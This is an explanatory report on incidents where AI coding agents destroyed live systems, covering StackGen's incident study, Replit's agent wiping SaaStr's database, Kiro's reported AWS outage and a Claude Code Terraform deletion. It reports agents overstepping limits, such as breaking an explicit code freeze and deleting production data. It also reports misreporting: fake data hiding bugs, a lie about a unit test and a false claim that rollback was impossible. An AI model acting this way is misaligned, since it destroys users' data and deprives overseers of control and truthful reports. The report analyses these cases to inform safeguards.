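# The StackGen report on AI agents that deleted company databases

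## The StackGen report and what it counted

In August 2026 StackGen, a company that sells AI agents for running cloud systems, reported at least nine documented cases in which AI agents had wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. These cases were a small part of its analysis of almost 180,000 public records of security, privacy and operational trouble. StackGen also concluded that incidents involving AI had grown sixfold in three years. Channel Dive, a trade news outlet, published the findings with comments from Sanjeev Sharma, StackGen's field chief technology officer.

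An incident is one event in which a system fails or causes harm. Most incidents don't involve AI, such as when a server runs out of memory, an engineer mistypes a setting, or a thief steals a password. A deletion by an AI agent differs from these because the agent has permission to delete the data, and typically nobody attacks the system and no part of it breaks.

### How an agent comes to delete a database

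An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by running commands and calling other software, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. According to PBS, an agent consists of a large language model with access to tools, such as web search, and a set of instructions. It works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a command, then ordinary software runs the command and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes the next command, and this continues until the task is done or somebody stops it. Nobody specifies the steps in advance, so an agent can do things its user neither asked for nor expected. In a minor example from PBS, a man told his agent to book a gym class, and it booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than the rules allowed.

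Commands that touch a company's systems need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a request is authorised. A developer may give an agent a credential for the task, or an agent running on a developer's laptop may use whatever logins the developer already has open. An agent may also find a token in a file while looking for something else. Aembit, a company that sells access controls, points out that an agent that has found a key can do everything the key permits, whether or not the task requires it.

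The amount depends on the token's scope, which is the set of actions and systems the token permits. Security engineers have a long-standing rule, called least privilege, that a user or program should get only the permissions its task needs. But in research that Aembit commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74% of organisations reported that agents often end up with more access than necessary. Aembit also describes a key that was for managing web domains but could delete storage volumes, the disks that hold a company's data.

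Most companies that write software run at least two versions of it. Production is the live system that customers use. Staging is a copy where engineers test changes before releasing them, and they expect to break it occasionally. An agent working in staging should not be able to reach production, and in a well-run company it can't, because its staging credential doesn't work there. The key in Aembit's example was not restricted to staging and worked on any system that accepted it.

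Engineers call an action destructive if it deletes or overwrites data or systems and may be impossible to undo. A one-line command can delete a database that holds years of records. Two common precautions are snapshots and soft deletes. A snapshot is a copy of a database or disk at one moment, so a company with last night's snapshot loses at most a day's data. A soft delete hides data for a set period, during which the owner can restore it, and then erases it.

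Snapshots and soft deletes can both fail to protect a database. If the same token can delete the database and its snapshots, one mistake can erase both. That happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, the car-rental software firm in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, where a coding agent erased the database and its backups. A soft delete helps only if the hosting platform applies it to every deletion request, including those that programs send without going through the website and its warning boxes.

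A database checks that the credential on each request is genuine and that its scope covers the action. It cannot check whether anyone at the company wanted the action. A deletion with a valid credential therefore requires no break-in. It passes every check that keeps intruders out, and the log records a permitted action by an authorised user.

This is awkward for security teams, whose tools mostly look for attackers. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a 2026 conference that a company's security operations centre cannot observe many significant AI risks, according to TechTarget. Porter also predicted that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would come from violations of company policy, including misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks.

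An approval step, which requires a person to agree before a command runs, is the obvious place to catch a mistaken command. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger collection of cases from the data security company Cyera, reports that almost all the deletions happened when a coding agent with direct access to a command line or code repository ran destructive commands without an approval step.

### The findings

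The growth figure is the most likely to be repeated, but it is hard to interpret. A sixfold rise over three years is roughly 80% a year if spread evenly. The figure counts incidents, and companies were using far more AI at the end of the period than at the start. If use grew more than sixfold, each use became less likely to produce an incident. StackGen's figure does not account for use, so it cannot show whether the risk per use rose or fell. Reporting habits may also have changed. For example, an engineer who would have blamed "a script" in 2023 might blame "an agent" in 2026.

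AI accounted for about 1 in 10 of the security, privacy and operational incidents in the records. This figure could be an average over the whole period or the latest value. If it is an average, and other incidents grew less than sixfold, then AI's share is now above a tenth and was well below that three years ago.

More than 1 in 4 incidents were outside the affected company's control. Channel Dive's wording is vague here, but it probably means that a supplier, such as a cloud host or a payment processor, was at fault. Incidents at third-party vendors take roughly three times longer to fix, which fits that reading. A company can put its engineers to work at once on its own failure, but when a supplier fails, it can only report the problem and wait.

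The totals do not show that a company running its own agent may still depend on an outside host for its database, its snapshots and any chance of recovering them. How long the company is down after a deletion may therefore depend on the host's staff.

StackGen also found that the median time to resolve an AI incident has stayed flat since 2023 in cloud infrastructure, payments, communications and among AI providers. Half of the incidents took less time than the median and half took more. The median is a sensible choice for this data because a few very long outages would raise an average, but it can also miss changes in those outages. If the longest tenth of incidents had doubled in length since 2023, the median would be the same.

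The median could also have stayed flat even if companies improved. They may have become quicker at handling every kind of AI incident they faced in 2023, while new and more difficult kinds, perhaps including agent deletions, kept the median from falling. The mix of incidents probably changed, since their number rose sixfold.

### Two totals and two time spans

Channel Dive puts the size of the study at almost 180,000 public records, while another figure in circulation is more than 109,000 incidents. Both could be right, because one incident can produce several records. When a cloud host fails, for example, the host posts a notice, some of its customers post their own, and a news site runs a story. StackGen may therefore have merged its records into incidents, at an average of about 1.65 records per incident. It is equally possible that StackGen discarded about 70,000 records as irrelevant,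 such as those of planned maintenance, or that the two totals come from different versions of the data.

The nine cases are a small share of incidents whichever total is used. They make up about 1 in 12,000 (0.008%) of 109,000 incidents, or 1 in 20,000 of 180,000. If AI was involved in a tenth of the 109,000, the nine make up about 1 in 1,200 of the AI incidents.

These figures are shares of recorded incidents, not the chance that an agent will delete a database, and they don't show whether that risk is high or low. If half of the 109,000 incidents had never entered the public record because some payment companies stopped posting notices, the share would double to about 1 in 6,000, even though agents had behaved no differently. Estimating the risk would require dividing the number of deletions by the number of tasks that agents carried out with the power to delete something, but no figure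 for total agent use exists. The number of deletions is also uncertain, because "at least nine documented cases" leaves out any company that restored its data from a snapshot and told nobody.

The time span is also unclear. Channel Dive reports that the nine cases occurred "since last year", while other descriptions of the report give the period as "the past year". For a report from August 2026, "since last year" most naturally means since January 2025, a span of up to 20 months, while "the past year" goes back only to August 2025. Nine cases is about one every ten weeks over the longer span and about one every six weeks over the shorter. An agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a company's database in July 2025, and that deletion could be among the nine only if the longer span is correct.

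Channel Dive does not list StackGen's nine cases either. Its article opens with the PocketOS deletion as an example of AI mishaps, without stating that StackGen counted it. The security company Adversa AI separately lists nine cases in which coding agents destroyed data, from June 2025 to July 2026. Nothing links the two lists, and Adversa AI's includes wiped personal drives, so the matching number is probably a coincidence.

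### What is known of the method

StackGen analysed public records, but very little else about its analysis is public. Channel Dive's account leaves out where the records came from, how StackGen decided what counted as an AI incident, and how it handled duplicates. Each could change the results substantially.

The findings offer some hints about the sources. A study can compute median repair times by sector only if its records include the start and end times of incidents. Public status pages, where online services announce outages and later mark them as resolved, are the records that most often include both. StackGen's four sectors are also typical of companies that keep such pages, so status pages probably supplied much of the data. They rarely cover privacy breaches, so StackGen must have used something else for those. Both conclusions are inferences.

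If it is right, the data share the known faults of status pages. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026*, which covers a separate analysis of more than 215 services, warns that providers decide for themselves what to post and how severe to call it. IncidentHub, a service that monitors such pages, measures duration from the provider's first acknowledgement until the provider marks the incident as resolved, which it notes can be later than the actual recovery. A flat median might reflect how promptly staff update a web page as much as how fast they repair things. It would reveal almost nothing about lost data, because a provider can truthfully mark an incident as resolved once the service is back up, even if a customer's records are permanently lost.

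The definition of an AI incident matters even more. TechTarget reported that Porter, at the same conference, named the lack of a shared definition as one of the main problems Gartner sees. Agents might cause incidents through model drift (a model's performance slips as conditions change), through prompt injection (an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads), or by doing things their builders never designed them to do, and each of these calls for a different remedy.

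A rough comparison suggests that StackGen's definition is very wide. One tenth of its data would be between 11,000 and 18,000 AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had reached only number 1618 by July 2026, even though its criteria are broad enough that recent entries include faked images, price-setting algorithms and layoffs. The consultancy RockCyber, which describes the database as an index of harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world, warns that it undercounts. Undercounting could explain part of the gap of seven to eleven times, but StackGen more likely counted a different kind of event. The monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists about 17,600 items, but it includes hazards that have not yet harmed anyone.

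Some of the incidents counted under AI may be plain outages of AI services. When a chatbot goes down for an hour, its provider posts a notice, and a count based on such notices could well include it as an AI incident. This is more plausible because AI providers are one of StackGen's four sectors. If so, much of the sixfold rise would come from outages at the many new AI services, and would not be evidence that agents delete things. Readers who see "AI incidents up sixfold" next to "agents destroyed live systems" will tend to connect the two without good reason.

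Duplicates would distort the vendor figure most, because a supplier's failure tends to produce many notices, one from each customer it hits. If StackGen did not merge them, "more than 1 in 4" is too high. Duplicates would distort the count of nine destructive cases least, because nine cases are few enough to check by hand. Outsiders could do so with a list of names and dates.

### StackGen's interest in the answer

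StackGen sells products that address the problem its report measured. The company, formerly AppCD, started with tools for setting up cloud infrastructure and later bought another firm, OpsVerse, to get its agent, Aiden, according to Intellyx's *StackGen*. AWS's *Aiden for Startups*, a discount offer from Amazon's cloud business, describes Aiden as doing operations work that startups have no staff for. At the end of November 2026, StackGen launched another product, a data model meant to give such agents knowledge of the company they work in (StackGen, 2026).

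StackGen also sells the restraints. With its *Aiden for InfraOps*, a company's platform team sets policies once, developers ask for infrastructure in plain language, and the product checks each request against the policies before anything goes live. Enterprise Management Associates' *StackGen Autonomous Infrastructure Platform*, a brief on an earlier launch, lists among the selling points 35% fewer security incidents and 30% fewer production outages, as reported by early customers. The study's findings that incidents are multiplying and repairs are not getting faster help StackGen market these products.

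StackGen's commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong. The company also has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, since it sells agents and doesn't want customers to conclude that they are too dangerous to use. It benefits most if customers believe that agents are safe with proper controls and unsafe without them, which is what Sharma argues. Its count of destructive cases even seems cautious, since nine is far fewer than the 65 deletions and cases of code destruction in Cyera's collection. The commercial interest is a bigger concern for the sixfold rise, because a broad definition of an AI incident would help the sales pitch and nobody outside the company can check it.

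Sharma compared agent incidents to stories of interns who accidentally delete an email database or cause an outage. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a sensible company would ask who gave an intern the power to wipe a database. Sharma also compared agents to a 15-year-old with a learner's permit, to whom nobody would hand the keys to a Ferrari, and agents likewise need limits on what they can do.

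The comparison with an intern is weaker on speed. An intern types a command, hesitates, and perhaps asks a colleague. According to Adversa AI, a coding agent produces dozens of commands a minute, and people tire of approving them and turn off the approval prompts. An intern who has caused one disaster is also unlikely to cause the same one again, whereas an agent may start its next task with no memory of the last.

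Sharma's case for guardrails doesn't distinguish instructions from permissions. He told Channel Dive that "we need better guardrails to instruct AI on what to do", and also that guardrails should manage what an agent can and cannot do. A model usually follows the instructions it reads but can override them, while permissions are enforced by another system, whatever the model writes. According to Cyera, the agent at PocketOS overrode explicit safety instructions; a token without permission to delete would have stopped it. Some of Sharma's advice does involve enforced limits, such as separating agents from one another and from systems they have no reason to access. He also recommends stress tests and full visibility into what a company's AI tools can do. StackGen is itself a vendor, and Sharma suggests that companies without the skills for this work bring in outside vendors, service providers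 or trainers.

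## Replit's agent and the SaaStr database, July 2025

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose website lets people build and publish software, deleted a database belonging to SaaStr after its user had told it to change nothing. The user was the investor Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for founders of software companies. He wrote about the project on X almost daily, so outsiders can check much of the order of events.

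Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July 2025, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives the same date. Channel Dive describes StackGen's period as "since last year", which includes that date only if it means since January 2025.

### The experiment and the freeze

Lemkin was trying vibe coding, in which the user describes an app in ordinary language and an AI writes it. He was delighted at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) collects his posts, starting with one from 12 July about a prototype he had built in a few hours. By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, and expected his charges to reach $8,000 a month.

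The app was a front end (the screens people use) for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reported that Replit's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A code freeze is a period in which a team stops changing its software. Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission. When he returned to the project, the records were gone. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission, and it said it had. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent listed lost records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When asked to rate the severity of its actions, the agent gave a score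 of 95 out of 100.

According to SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent queried the database, got empty results, and then ran destructive commands on the live data. It is unclear why the results were empty, since the database apparently still held its records. The agent may have queried the wrong place. If it took the database to be empty or broken, it could have treated rebuilding it as harmless, but that is a guess.

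Much of this sequence comes from the agent's own explanation, in which it wrote that it had "panicked", and a model can produce such an explanation even if it is inaccurate. In the same apology, the agent mentioned destroying "months of work", although the project was nine days old. The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built pet project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, used the word too, and confirmed that the agent had deleted the data.

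### One database for development and production

An app connects to its database using a connection string, a line of text containing the database's address, a user name and a password. According to Tessl, a company that makes AI coding tools, Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live customer data. Any database command the agent ran while building the app therefore acted on the live records, and the agent didn't have to find a stray key or escape from a test environment to reach them.

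Programmers routinely delete tables during development. They drop and rebuild them as a design changes, and automated tests often empty them so that every run starts from the same state. This does no harm if the tables hold only test data. Lemkin ran into the same problem again on 20 July, when he found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test (a check on one small piece of code) without deleting a database.

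SaaStr admits it never imagined that the app's preview and live versions shared a database. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that it had always been possible to separate them, but only through manual configuration (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). The user is therefore partly responsible. But Replit advertised its product with the story of a manager who had no coding skills, and someone like that is unlikely to know there is anything to configure.

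The freeze, by contrast, failed because no software checked the model's commands against it before they reached the database. Lemkin declared the freeze in conversation with the agent, so it reached the model as text, along with his other requests and the results of earlier commands. That text could only make a destructive command less likely.

Enforcing the freeze would have required restricting the agent's access to the database, for example by giving it an account that could read but not write. Locking the code alone would not have protected the records, because they were in the database and not in the code files. According to SaaStr, Replit gave users no way to enforce even a code freeze. On 20 July Lemkin posted the same complaint about vibe coding apps in general, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again within seconds.

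### The invented records

Many reports conflated the deletion with two other failures: the agent had invented about 4,000 user records and had wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover his data. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), for example, describes the agent deleting the database and then fabricating reports and user data to hide the deletion, but Lemkin's posts give a different order of events.

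On 18 July, before he found the database gone, Lemkin complained that the agent had been deceptive all day. He wrote that it had kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test. Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* also describes a fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. The article dates the agent's admission that it had been "lazy and deceptive" to day 7 of the experiment and the deletion to day 8. Tom's Hardware gives the same order but puts the fake data on day 8 and the discovery of the deletion on day 9.

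The 4,000 records are harder to date. Lemkin described them in a LinkedIn video after a weekend of further work with the agent, and The Register lists them among the agent's other errors without giving a date. They were probably part of the fake data he had complained about before the deletion. None of the posts The Register quotes suggests that the agent made them to replace the deleted executive records, and Lemkin had the real records back by 19 July.

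In the same video, Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, "not to do this". According to SaaStr's account, those warnings were about the code freeze. In The Register's article, the remark directly follows a mention of the fictional people, so Lemkin may have meant that he had told the agent not to invent data. It is therefore unclear whether all eleven warnings were against the kind of action that deleted the database.

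"Cover-up" fairly describes the effect of the fake data, which hid bugs from the person who needed to know about them, but it describes the deletion poorly. When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed the deletion and listed what it had destroyed. Its false statement about recovery also made the damage look worse than it was. Lemkin did write that the agent "hid and lied about it", and it may have reported nothing until he asked, but outsiders cannot check that without the full conversation.

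### The rollback that worked

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not work on databases. Both statements were wrong. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune reports that he recovered the data himself, while Tessl credits Replit. The "significant data loss" listed in the AI Incident Database lasted about a day.

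The rollback feature was two months old. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described it in May on the blog of Neon, which hosted databases for Replit's apps. As the agent worked, Replit saved checkpoints of the app's code, its database and the agent's memory. Neon kept a history of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. To roll back, Neon created a branch, a version of the database that starts from its state at a chosen moment. A branch reuses data already stored, so it takes almost no time to make. Replit then replaced the damaged database with the branch. The agent's commands had changed the current version of SaaStr's data but left the history intact.

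SaaStr says the trouble arose partly because the agent could not access Replit's documentation. A feature launched in May 2025 was probably also too recent to appear in the models' training data. The agent most likely presented a plausible guess as fact. The guess could still have done serious harm, because a user who believed it might have let the seven days run out.

The Stack had little sympathy because, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned about AI.

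### What Replit changed

Masad responded on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. Masad also announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code.

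Replit released the separate databases the next day, a Monday, according to Tessl. *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, Plushcap's summary of Replit's announcement, describes them as a beta for new apps at first, with existing apps to follow. The change confused some owners of existing apps. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one reported that the label "Development Database" had suddenly appeared on a database full of live customer data. On 1 August Replit released a redesigned database screen that made the two kinds of database easier to tell apart, according to its release notes, *August 1, 2025* (2025).

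According to *Development and production*, part of Replit's current documentation, the workspace and the published app each have their own connection string, and the agent cannot modify the production database. In February 2026, Replit gave the agent read-only access to production data (Replit, 2026). The agent reads from a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes, so it can see customers' records but cannot delete them.

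Data can still be lost in some ways. When a user publishes an update, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the production database. If the agent has removed a column, publishing deletes that column and its data from production. Replit warns the user about such changes, lets them test the changes on a copy of the production database, and waits for their approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning. An app may also use another company's database, in which case the spokesperson advised developers to set their own access controls.

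Replit took longer to change older apps. Under the earlier system, an app, any copy of it, and the published versions of both all used the same database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

Checkpoint rollback, which recovered Lemkin's records, now restores only the development database. For the production database, Replit's *Data recovery* describes a continuous history that lets an owner restore the data to any second in the past seven days. The owner can shorten that window to six hours or turn the history off, and owners on paid plans can add daily snapshots. By 1 August 2025, Replit had also given the agent access to the company's documentation, so it is better placed to explain these options.

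The planning-only mode did not arrive until September, when Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) announced it as Plan mode. In the current version, which Replit's *Plan mode* describes, the user turns on a switch beside the chat box, and the agent then answers questions and draws up task lists without modifying code or data. It starts building once the user approves a plan. This comes closer to a freeze than Lemkin's instruction did, though SaaStr doubted from the start that such a mode would enforce one. How well it does so depends largely on whether Replit removes the agent's editing tools in Plan mode or only tells the model not to use them, which Replit's guide does not explain.

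Replit's guides differ on whether planning needs a separate mode. *Plan vs build mode* tells users that they can ask for a plan in plain language, without a separate mode. Users who want only a plan should say so explicitly. Replit's general guide to the agent, however, describes Plan mode and its switch. A user who relies on a plain request depends, as Lemkin did, on an instruction that the model can override, but the agent no longer has a write connection to the production database Replit provides.

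## Amazon's Kiro agent and the AWS outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, went down for about 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times was the first to report the outage, in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and connections the service ran on. The exact day is unknown, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December as an approximation.

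The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in mainland China. In a statement printed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS said the outage occurred in one of its two regions there. A region is a group of data centres that runs largely independently of the rest. Quinn (2026) contends in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer failed for all of AWS in mainland China. Both accounts could be right if a single region ran the service for all of mainland China.

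Quinn, a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, adds that Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from a written template. He gives no source for this, but it would help explain Kiro's choice. Engineers who have a template often delete a broken environment and rebuild it, because that can be quicker than finding the fault. In production, though, customers have no service until the rebuild is finished.

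No account of the outage mentions lost customer data. Cost Explorer displays billing records, so it can go down without the records being lost, and Amazon says its storage and database services kept running. The running system disappeared in this outage, unlike at SaaStr, where the app survived but its records disappeared for a day. StackGen's count includes destroyed live systems, and December 2025 falls within the period it covers on either reading, but there is no evidence that StackGen counted this outage.

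### The engineer's permissions

AWS controls access through roles, which are named sets of permissions. An engineer who takes on a role receives temporary credentials with those permissions, and an agent that the engineer starts can normally use those credentials too. A company can give the agent its own narrower role, but somebody has to set that up.

According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved in the December outage had "broader permissions than expected", so Kiro had them too.

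A second person's approval should have been the next barrier. Amazon normally requires a colleague to approve this kind of change, and Gizmodo reports that Kiro's proposed changes typically need approval from two people. A colleague might have pointed out that customers were using the environment, or asked whether a smaller repair would do. But the engineers involved in December didn't need anyone else's approval. The most likely explanation is that the engineer's role allowed changes without it, though Amazon has not published the details. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access only after the outage, which suggests that the earlier requirement was a custom, or a rule with exceptions.

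Some engineers outside Amazon were surprised that anyone had this much access. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026, the day after the story appeared. It attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It had already told the Financial Times that AI tools were involved only by coincidence, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting.

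Amazon described the damage as very small. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

Much of this is persuasive. A role that lets one engineer delete a production service without a colleague's agreement is dangerous whether a person or an agent uses it, since a tired engineer who mistakes production for staging could do the same damage. Correcting the role would have removed that danger for both, which taking Kiro away would not have done. Ordinary automation can also do far more harm. In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Amazon's own Alexa, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

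Amazon's reply addresses the permissions that made the reported deletion possible, but not Kiro's role in choosing it. A conventional script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and the newspaper's sources say Kiro itself chose deletion as the remedy. As TechTarget points out, Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The claims that Kiro deleted the environment and that the interruption lasted 13 hours therefore rest on anonymous sources. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted.

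Kiro's default setting matters more than Amazon acknowledges in its statement. If Kiro asked for permission to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had turned off permission requests, the engineer's mistake was trusting an agent with production, and Kiro alone chose the deletion. The phrase "without intervention" suggests the second possibility, but Amazon hasn't said which happened.

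Users of the public version of Kiro can turn the requests off in several ways. They can list trusted commands, which then run without approval, or switch on a "trust-all" setting in the command-line version. Kiro's guide warns users never to use "trust-all" in production, and advises them to give the agent AWS credentials with minimal permissions while it is on. Amazon's engineers may have had a different set-up. Kiro has since replaced the list of trusted commands, which matched only a command's opening characters. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes the new system, in which one rule can block a whole class of operations, whichever tool the agent uses.

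Amazon's claim of coincidence is harder to assess. Engadget reports that its managers wanted 80% of staff to use Kiro every week. If most engineers use the tool, it will be in use during many outages it didn't cause, which supports Amazon's claim. In this case, though, Kiro reportedly carried out the deletion. To show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need some reason to think the engineer would have caused a similar outage without it, and Amazon has offered none. It also hasn't published any figures comparing mistakes made with and without AI tools. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product.

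The Decoder argues that the new safeguards, which included staff training and peer review, cast doubt on Amazon's claim of user error. This is one of the weaker objections, because companies also add checks after human mistakes, and mandatory peer review also applies to commands that people type themselves.

The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. The Financial Times reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company. Amazon therefore accepts that there was an incident but denies that it affected AWS.

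At least one team at Kiro now prevents its agent from running such commands. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that uses read-only AWS accounts to investigate alarms on Kiro's live systems. Almost 97% of its tool calls only read information. After an alarm at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. An agent with the same access could have investigated the fault in Cost Explorer but could not have deleted the environment. The post covers a single team, so it doesn't show how widely AWS has adopted this approach.

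### The shopping site outages of March 2026

Three weeks after the dispute over Kiro, Amazon was arguing with the Financial Times again, this time about its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four incidents of the most severe class in one week. The worst, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon said at the time that "a software code deployment" was responsible.

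Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. An internal document for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many systems or customers. It traced the trend to the third quarter and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

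Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits CNBC with reporting the removal. Neither article explains why it was removed. Amazon may have concluded that the wording was wrong or expected it to leak. According to CNBC, Treadwell acknowledged in his own note that safeguards for the use of generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

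Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", saying that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. That explains why the outage was so large, but the bad advice helped to start it.

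Amazon's statement is about a few outages within a single week, and the internal document was about a pattern going back months, so both may be accurate. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several of the earlier incidents and to only one in March. The Amazon Q incident, which happened outside AWS, might have been among the earlier ones, but that is a guess.

Reports also conflict about what Amazon changed afterwards. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wanted senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* then described three months of stricter rules for critical systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. These accounts are compatible if the extra approvals depend on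 how critical a system is, regardless of whether the engineer used AI.

### Agents' actions, AI-written code and AI advice

The phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes" could describe an agent that deletes an environment, a program that an AI helped write, or an engineer who acts on a chatbot's answer, and a company needs different precautions against each.

When an agent acts on a live system, as Kiro reportedly did, its commands take effect immediately. Without an approval step, nobody reviews a command before it runs, so the company relies on limits to the agent's permissions to prevent damage.

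AI-written code takes effect only when somebody releases it, so colleagues can read it and run automated tests first. The company can then release it to a few customers before the rest, and can usually return to the previous version if it fails. David Loker, a vice president at the code-review software company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. It would have taken down the production database if released. If an agent had run equivalent commands directly on the database, nobody would have had a chance to catch the mistake beforehand.

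These checks work only if people carry them out. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer review the code. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Of those developers, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's saved code).

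A person made the change that caused the March incident that involved AI, so restricting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented it. An up-to-date wiki might have prevented it, and limiting how far one team's change could spread would have made it smaller. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance.

A count of live systems destroyed by agents should therefore include the December outage, if the Financial Times's sources are right, but not the March outages as Amazon describes them. A broader count of incidents involving AI, like the one behind StackGen's sixfold rise, could reasonably also include the outage that began with the outdated wiki.

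## Claude Code and the DataTalks.Club servers, early 2026

On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live system behind DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. It removed the servers, the network, the database and its automatic snapshots. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, had been using the agent to move a different website to AWS. He was experienced with Terraform, the program that carried out the deletion, and his courses teach it.

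Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Grigorev. He published *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* about a week afterwards, and later gave an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Nolan published her article in March. The incident falls within StackGen's period on either reading of that period, but nothing shows that StackGen counted it.

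### Terraform and its state file

Setting up a website on AWS by hand means working through many screens of settings, and the work is hard to repeat exactly. With HashiCorp's Terraform, engineers instead write text configuration files that describe the system they want, such as a database, two servers and the network that joins them. Terraform then sends AWS the requests that create it. Engineers call this infrastructure as code.

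Terraform also keeps a state file, which links each entry in the configuration to a real object at AWS by that object's ID. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes used labels attached to the objects instead, but some objects cannot carry labels. If a database is missing from the state file, Terraform treats it as if it did not exist, even if it is running and holds customers' data.

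Engineers mostly use three Terraform commands. "Plan" compares the configuration with the state file and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. "Apply" makes those changes, normally after the user has typed "yes". "Destroy" deletes every object that Terraform manages, in practice everything in the state file. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* says that engineers will not usually want to destroy long-lived production systems, and recommends the command for removing temporary ones. But it will also delete a live database unless the owner has added protection.

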